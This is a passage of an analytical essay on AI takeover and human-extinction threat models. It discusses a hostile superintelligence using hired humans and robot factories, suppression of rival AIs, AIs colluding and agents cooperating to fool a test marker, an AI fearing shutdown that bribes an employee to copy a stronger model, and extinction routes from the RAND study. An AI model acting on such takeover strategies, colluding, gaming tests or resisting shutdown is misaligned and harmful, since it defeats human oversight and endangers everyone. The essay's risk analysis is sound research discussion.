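If no other AI can challenge it, a hostile superintelligence can recover from many failures. It can open another factory under a new name when the police close one, and hire someone else when a foreman quits. It could take 20 years instead of five, as long as people never organised a lasting defence. The ten-step plan's author therefore thinks the fourth step, in which the AI stops other superintelligences from existing, is the decisive one, and that it hardly matters how long the rest takes after that.

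If there are rivals, the same delays endanger the plan, because another superintelligence could use the time to catch up, discover the plan and fight back. The author regards that as a fair fight and a different scenario from the plan. This step also divided voters in the 2023 poll more than any other.

The AI would have to prevent every company and government in the world from building a competitor, using only ordinary technology and without revealing why. The plan doesn't explain how it would do this. Even people who try to limit AI development openly, with the law on their side, find it extremely difficult. The AI might buy competing companies, support campaigns to ban new models, or sabotage research, but each of these would attract attention, and a single laboratory that it missed could still build a competitor.

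Rival AIs are a particular problem for the hired-humans plan because it is slow. The leading models of late 2026 come from competing companies and are close in ability. If the first superintelligence were a year ahead of the second, and the robot build-up took five years, the first would face a rival for the last four. Yudkowsky's AI, which needs only a week, could finish before any competitor existed. Someone who rejects nanotechnology and accepts the slower plan therefore has to explain what the other AIs would be doing meanwhile.

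### The case that other AIs would defend people

Obedient AIs could work openly. Their owners could buy computers for them, the police could act on what they found, and banks could give them records that a hidden AI would have to steal. If they had 100 times as much computing power as the hostile AI and were about as capable, they could check far more companies than it could create. They might notice that 30 unrelated firms wrote their contracts in the same style, or that their profits all ended up in robot factories. For this to save us, several things have to be true:

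- Enough of the other AIs have to want to protect people, or reliably obey people who do.
- They have to become capable enough before the hostile AI is ready to act.
- People have to give them access to the information and systems they need.
- Defence can't be so much harder than attack that even a large advantage is useless.

The most important of these is whether the other AIs are on our side. Unlike the attacker, a defending AI has to be trustworthy as well as powerful. If developers can't reliably make an AI safe, building a second one to guard against the first may only add another danger.

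Whether defenders would be ready in time depends on how long the attack takes. Suppose that preventing an attack takes an AI twice as capable as the attacker, and that the best AIs double in capability every year. Defenders would then be ready about a year after the hostile AI first became dangerous, which is far too late to stop a one-week attack but early enough to disrupt a five-year one.

A careful government could also weaken people's defenses by restricting powerful AI, since companies would obey the rules while a hostile AI would ignore them. The June order took two advanced models away from law-abiding customers, and Anthropic argued that people who protect computer systems use the same sort of ability every day. In an emergency, officials might have to choose between switching off every advanced AI and relying on some of them, which would be very hard if they couldn't tell which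 ones were loyal.

It is also unclear whether attack is easier than defence. An attacker can choose the weakest of a thousand targets, all of which the defender has to protect. But the AI in this scenario has to defend its own factories, money and workers for years, and its opponents need only one good reason to close it down. The advantage would shift towards the AI when it stopped building and began to attack.

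Some defences don't depend on the goodwill of any AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a proposal to protect essential infrastructure so well that even a superintelligence couldn't do much harm through it. If this worked, it would also protect people from a dictator or company with an obedient AI, and the world could tolerate a few dangerous models. But it would be difficult, and it would defend better against hacking than against an AI that legally bought what it needed.

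### The case that AIs would side with each other

Karnofsky doesn't think that having many AIs would create a balance of power. In his view, a balance works when the AIs serve different people who keep each other in check. If the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate, the AIs that people were counting on for protection would side with the other AIs, and the important comparison would be between the numbers and resources of AIs and those of humans.

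This follows from his premises, but one of them is that people consistently build AIs that coordinate against humanity. Without that assumption, it is less obvious why the AIs would cooperate. An AI that wants to make paperclips and another that wants to prove theorems might both do better without humans, but they would then have to share the Earth with each other. Each might reasonably see the other as a greater threat than humans are. They would need an agreement that still held after people were gone, with no court to enforce it.

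The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far that AIs will help each other without being told to. Cotra was surprised by how unselfish the agents were. The group's experiments often required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn something, and the agents pressed each other to do this. Several volunteers ended their own runs early. Neither Cotra nor Forlini mentions any agent that warned a human, even among those that refused to join.

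However, these agents came from one company, had similar training and were all taking the same test. They had a common interest in fooling the marker, and Forlini reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was curiosity about how it worked. Their cooperation makes it more believable that copies of one model would work together, but it is much weaker evidence that a model from Anthropic would help a model from OpenAI to kill people.

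A hostile AI that tried to recruit other AIs would risk being reported, as a human conspirator would. If it approached 20 AIs and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it to a human, the chance that at least one would do so is about 88 per cent. If all 20 were copies of one model, they would probably respond in much the same way, so the chance could be close to 10 per cent. People would therefore be safer with defending AIs that differed from one another, provided that most of them were trustworthy.

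Even an AI that didn't care about people might report a hostile rival to them, because getting humans to shut the rival down would be easier than fighting it. The AI would only need evidence that people could check for themselves, such as bank records or the location of a factory, so it could do this even if it were weaker than its rival and controlled no robots. People would still have to decide whether to believe the accusation, and the hostile AI could make accusations too.

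## From control to the death of everyone

An AI that had overcome its opponents and built a working robot industry would have taken over, because people could no longer stop or correct it. Everyone might still be alive at that point. Extinction needs a separate argument, because the AI would have to be able to kill every person and have a reason to do it.

People who estimate the danger often conflate the two claims. AI insiders use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation. Academic terms can be just as ambiguous. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining such a catastrophe as human extinction and finds at least two problems with the definition.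 So someone who gives a high chance of doom, or of existential catastrophe, may not be predicting that everyone will die.

### Most people and all people

A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, more people than now live in France. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease which killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

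Suppose a disaster kills 99 out of every 100 living people each time it strikes. Three strikes would leave about 8,000 people, which is still enough by Vermeer's standard, and a fourth would leave about 80. Killing the same share would probably get harder each time, because the survivors would mostly be the people who were hardest to reach, such as islanders, submarine crews and anyone careful enough to hide.

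*Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, sets out similar conditions. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. These conditions are hard for an asteroid or a plague to meet because, unlike a hostile AI, neither would search for survivors.

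### The RAND study

The most detailed attempt to work out whether an AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Vermeer and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As in the thought experiment, they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

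The three researchers examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains that even if it launched every warhead in the world, people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed to kill them all. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, also concluded that nuclear war threatens the whole world but not the survival of the species, though he considers its consequences highly uncertain.

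The researchers were less sure about disease. They thought engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The AI would then have to find those communities and kill their members some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the researchers couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction and couldn't rule it out.

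Heating the planet gave the most worrying result. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But deliberately releasing enough of certain gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential disproof of their own hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. An AI would have to run a large chemical industry for a long time and hide both its purpose and its effects from people whose job is to monitor such things.

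Vermeer calls all of this "immensely challenging" for an AI but not impossible, and says none of it could happen by accident. That is a fair summary of the three attacks taken separately, but the report also considers combinations, in which a second attack kills people who survived the first. It notes too that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The report doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and Vermeer doubts that such estimates are much use to governments.

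The researchers also listed what an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the aim of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail. The hired-humans scenario assumes the first and mostly describes how an AI might get the other three. The AI persuades people to help by paying them wages, gains physical power through robot factories, and becomes self-sufficient so that it no longer needs maintainers. A sceptic who accepts the RAND list can therefore still dispute the earlier steps of the scenario. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

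### An opponent already in charge

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns about such risks, published a reply the following month. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it complains that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. Its more important objection is that they looked at the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in a country in order to control it. When German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered, although it had 9 million inhabitants:

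deaths needed for control = 1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01 per cent

An AI might likewise need to kill very few people to gain control. After that, the Observatory argues, it could cause human extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

A reader objected that losing control to an AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and that the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, since RAND had deliberately studied methods of killing. The answer was that a ruler can make some of its subjects kill others, or have them build weapons for an invented reason. Many genocides needed only simple technology once the killers were in control. The AI also wouldn't have to hurry, since people would probably never regain control.

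The reader is right about the physics, but most of the obstacles in the RAND study are things that free people do, such as closing a border, inspecting a factory or sending a warning. An AI that ran the ports, the factories and the police would face far fewer of these obstacles. If its first attack left 800,000 survivors, it could then begin a long search for them. Even if it had only a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a particular hidden community, it would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding that community within a century (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994).

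The Dutch comparison is weaker than the argument it supports. People surrender because they expect to live, so they would have no reason to surrender to an AI they knew wanted everyone dead. The AI would have to keep hiding its intentions after it took control, or people would scatter and fight. It would also have to stay in control throughout the search, with no rival AI to interrupt it. Even then, control might not be enough to find everyone, since a government can rule a country for decades without knowing where every inhabitant is.

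The disagreement also affects what people should do. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic monitoring. These measures would make a single attack harder, whoever was behind it. They would help much less against an AI that had already taken over the organisations that enforce them, so anyone who finds the Observatory's argument convincing will want to prevent the takeover itself.

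### Would it bother?

Being able to kill everyone isn't a reason to do it, and an indifferent AI would have less reason to once people were powerless.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to us would kill us anyway. Plants, animals and people contain energy that it could use for something else. It might also collect so much of the Sun's light that the Earth froze. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of us than to watch us forever. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

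Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Soares had left out the numbers. Christiano guesses that killing humanity would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of the AI's loss from sparing us would come from expanding slightly more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, a delay he puts at about a month. Even a very slight preference for our survival could outweigh that loss. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in.

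Soares's own figures support Christiano. He recalls, without having checked, that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. An AI that killed everything for fuel would therefore make a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight. The argument about a second superintelligence is stronger, because the AI could lose much more. But another commenter answers that an AI with so many resources could assign several superintelligent guards to each human.

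Soares accepts that he hasn't thought much about this, and says he only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He also thinks that getting an AI to care about us even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it completely safe. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a mind that would reliably care nothing about the civilisation that made it. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has seen a superintelligence's settled preferences.

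Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, mostly for reasons other than wanting resources. Several AIs might be at war with one another and unable to risk even a few days' delay. A fairly weak AI might have to kill people to make sure they couldn't fight back. Or the AI might dislike people, since a slight preference about people can be for or against them.

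Ryan Greenblatt has tried to put probabilities on these reasons, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he thinks there is about a 25 per cent chance that every human dies as a result within 300 years. He divides it up like this:

| Why everyone dies after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| The AIs' industry destroys what people need to live | 15% |
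| Killing people helps the AIs to gain or keep power | 5% |
| The AIs actively want people dead | 4% |

The first figure is fairly low because Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that sparing us would take few of the AIs' resources. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep us alive, and about an 80 per cent chance that a slight motive would be enough, which gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that they would spare us. A slight motive might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, competed fiercely with one another, or never got round to something that mattered so little to them.

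Many people could die without everyone dying. Greenblatt guesses that if humanity survived, about 35 per cent of people would still be killed on average, so:

expected share of people who die = 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, and other people's numbers differ. One commenter on Soares's essay guessed that an AI in control would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. That implies about a 33 per cent chance of extinction, which the commenter later decided was too high. As Axios notes, there is no scientific way to determine such odds. The estimates are mainly useful for showing how someone can expect a takeover to be terrible and still think humanity would probably survive it.

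They also show how much the thought experiment depends on assuming that the AI is hostile. An AI whose purpose is to kill people won't spare them, however few resources that would take. But Greenblatt thinks a wish to kill people accounts for only a small part of the danger, and he considers it the motive least likely to cause our extinction.

### Does the difference matter?

Greenblatt argues that, for most decisions, it makes little difference whether an AI takeover has a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction, because even the survivors would have lost control of the future for good. Christiano similarly says that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

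A commenter on Soares's essay disagrees, writing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up controlling distant galaxies. In the commenter's view, telling people that they will almost certainly die, if that isn't true, would be like a climate activist claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

Both views are reasonable because they are about different things. People can decide whether to prevent an AI takeover without knowing exactly how many people it would kill. But anyone who claims that an AI with only an internet connection could cause human extinction has to explain how the last people would die, and showing that disempowerment would be bad isn't enough.

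### Trade, tax or theft

A selfish AI might also keep people alive because they are useful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc owned by people and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson assumes that the AI can control any helpers it has, whereas Gans's AI is afraid to create helpers it can't control. He then makes people's position worse and worse to find out when they would lose everything.

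At first, a government can punish the AI for stealing, so the AI buys the zinc as long as the threat is credible. The threat is credible if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength. If it takes too much, people will move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it takes only a little at a time.

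In the third case there is nowhere to go. One AI dominates everyone and can take whatever it likes, but if it takes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce more next year. Thompson compares it to a dictator who taxes his subjects instead of robbing them, because he will be living off them for a long time. The AI prefers taxing to stealing if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s is the smaller amount it can steal in each later year, and T is the tax it could collect each year. The AI's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a unit of zinc received next year compared with one received now. For example, suppose it could steal 100 tonnes in the first year and 10 tonnes a year afterwards, or collect 40 tonnes of tax every year. It would choose the tax if δ were at least 60 ÷ 90, or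 about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than that, since it has no natural lifespan.

In the last case the AI has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, so that there is nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance, and Thompson shows that a patient enough AI would do so.

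Thompson concludes that people suffer the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, they can't get away from it, and it is impatient. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to rob us. His other outcomes aren't all pleasant either. He admits that the AI in the third case might enslave people, and says only that it would have reason to keep them healthy.

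The model describes the early part of the hired-humans scenario quite well. As long as the AI depends on workers who can resign, and police can arrest its managers, it does better by paying wages and obeying the law. But this behaviour is not evidence of good intentions, and it ends when those circumstances change.

Once the AI is self-sufficient, with robots that can mine zinc, it loses nothing if people stop producing it, and it has no tax revenue to protect. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better than us at everything might leave the dull work to people, because its own thinking time would be more valuable elsewhere. This argument, which economists call comparative advantage, is a good one for trade when the only question is who does which job. But people also use land, food and energy, and if the AI could produce more by giving the same land and energy to robots, it would gain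 by replacing them. People replaced horses with machines even though horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some work.

Thompson's model leaves out the benefit that a hostile AI would get from killing people. Suppose the AI values everyone's death as much as 1,000 tonnes of zinc. If it collects 40 tonnes a year in tax and has a patience of 0.99, all the tax it will ever collect is worth 4,000 tonnes to it now (40 ÷ (1 − 0.99)). It would do better to let people live, even though it wants them dead. If robots reduce the value of human work to nothing, the same AI would do better to kill everyone. An AI with a weak wish to kill people could therefore let them live only until it no longer needed them.

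In the hired-humans scenario, an AI's patience also no longer protects people. The patient AI in Thompson's third case holds back to get more zinc later, but here it is waiting for its robots. An impatient AI might attack too early and fail.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that is indifferent to what people own. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, but might ruin their surroundings as a side effect of its work. They could then try to pay it to be more careful. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that can already make or take everything it wants. They would have even less chance of paying an AI to spare them if its main goal was to kill them.

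### Deaths from war, misuse or neglect

Not all the ways in which AI might kill everyone involve a hostile machine. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each of their five groups of disasters with a story:

| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, and solar panels replace farms | Most of the remaining people |
| States | Automated armies answer each attack with a bigger one | Almost everyone |
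| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one uses a biological weapon | Most people |
| Individuals | Groups that want to end humanity rehearse their attack in simulations | Most people, or everyone |
| The AI itself | AIs take control, build a robot economy and then use living things as raw material | Everyone |

Only the last of these stories clearly leaves no survivors, and in it the AIs already rule the world when the final killing begins. This fits the Observatory's argument that control makes extinction much easier, but it isn't strong evidence, since the stories only show what two people consider possible. Critch and Tsimerman also weren't trying to end every story with no survivors, because they count a disaster that kills almost everyone as "omnicide" too.

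In the story where nobody intends to kill, the robots are the same as in the hired-humans scenario and equally self-sufficient. They take over jobs legally and come to outnumber human voters, so people lose their wages and most of their political power. Covering fields with equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. An investigator looking for a hostile AI would find nothing, because every company would be doing what its customers paid for. People would have to protect themselves through laws about land, property and political rights.

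In the stories about war and misuse, humans supply the intention and much of the equipment. An AI's lack of a body hardly matters there, because armies, companies and terrorists already have people, buildings and weapons. Critch and Tsimerman put each disaster in the first group that fits, so even a disaster caused by a superintelligence that hired workers and built robots on a doomsday cult's orders would go in the group for individuals.

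The story about AIs that intend to kill is the closest to the thought experiment. In it, a strong taboo keeps the most capable AIs inside special facilities, where they run companies by giving instructions to human employees. Many of these employees know that robots could do their jobs if the rules allowed it. A less capable AI that runs a social media service starts to worry that people might switch it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who hands over a copy of one of the more capable AIs. The two AIs take over the internet and many of the world's robots, and announce that they are in charge.

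More than a few per cent but less than half of people accept the AIs as the new government. The AIs and their supporters win the war that follows. The survivors lead pleasant lives and don't notice that the AIs are building a robot economy that can run without humans. When that economy is finished, the AIs begin to use plants, animals and people as materials and fuel for a new generation of machines.

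This scenario also has hired workers, robots and a self-sufficient economy, but the AIs take over before the robot build-up instead of after it. That makes the build-up much easier, because nobody is left with the power to investigate it. It also makes the motive for killing everyone harder to explain. These AIs have no particular wish to kill anyone and have spent years keeping people comfortable, so Christiano could reasonably ask why they would destroy the survivors for such a tiny gain. The hired-humans scenario avoids that question by assuming the AI is hostile, but that AI has to build its robots while people are still free to stop it.
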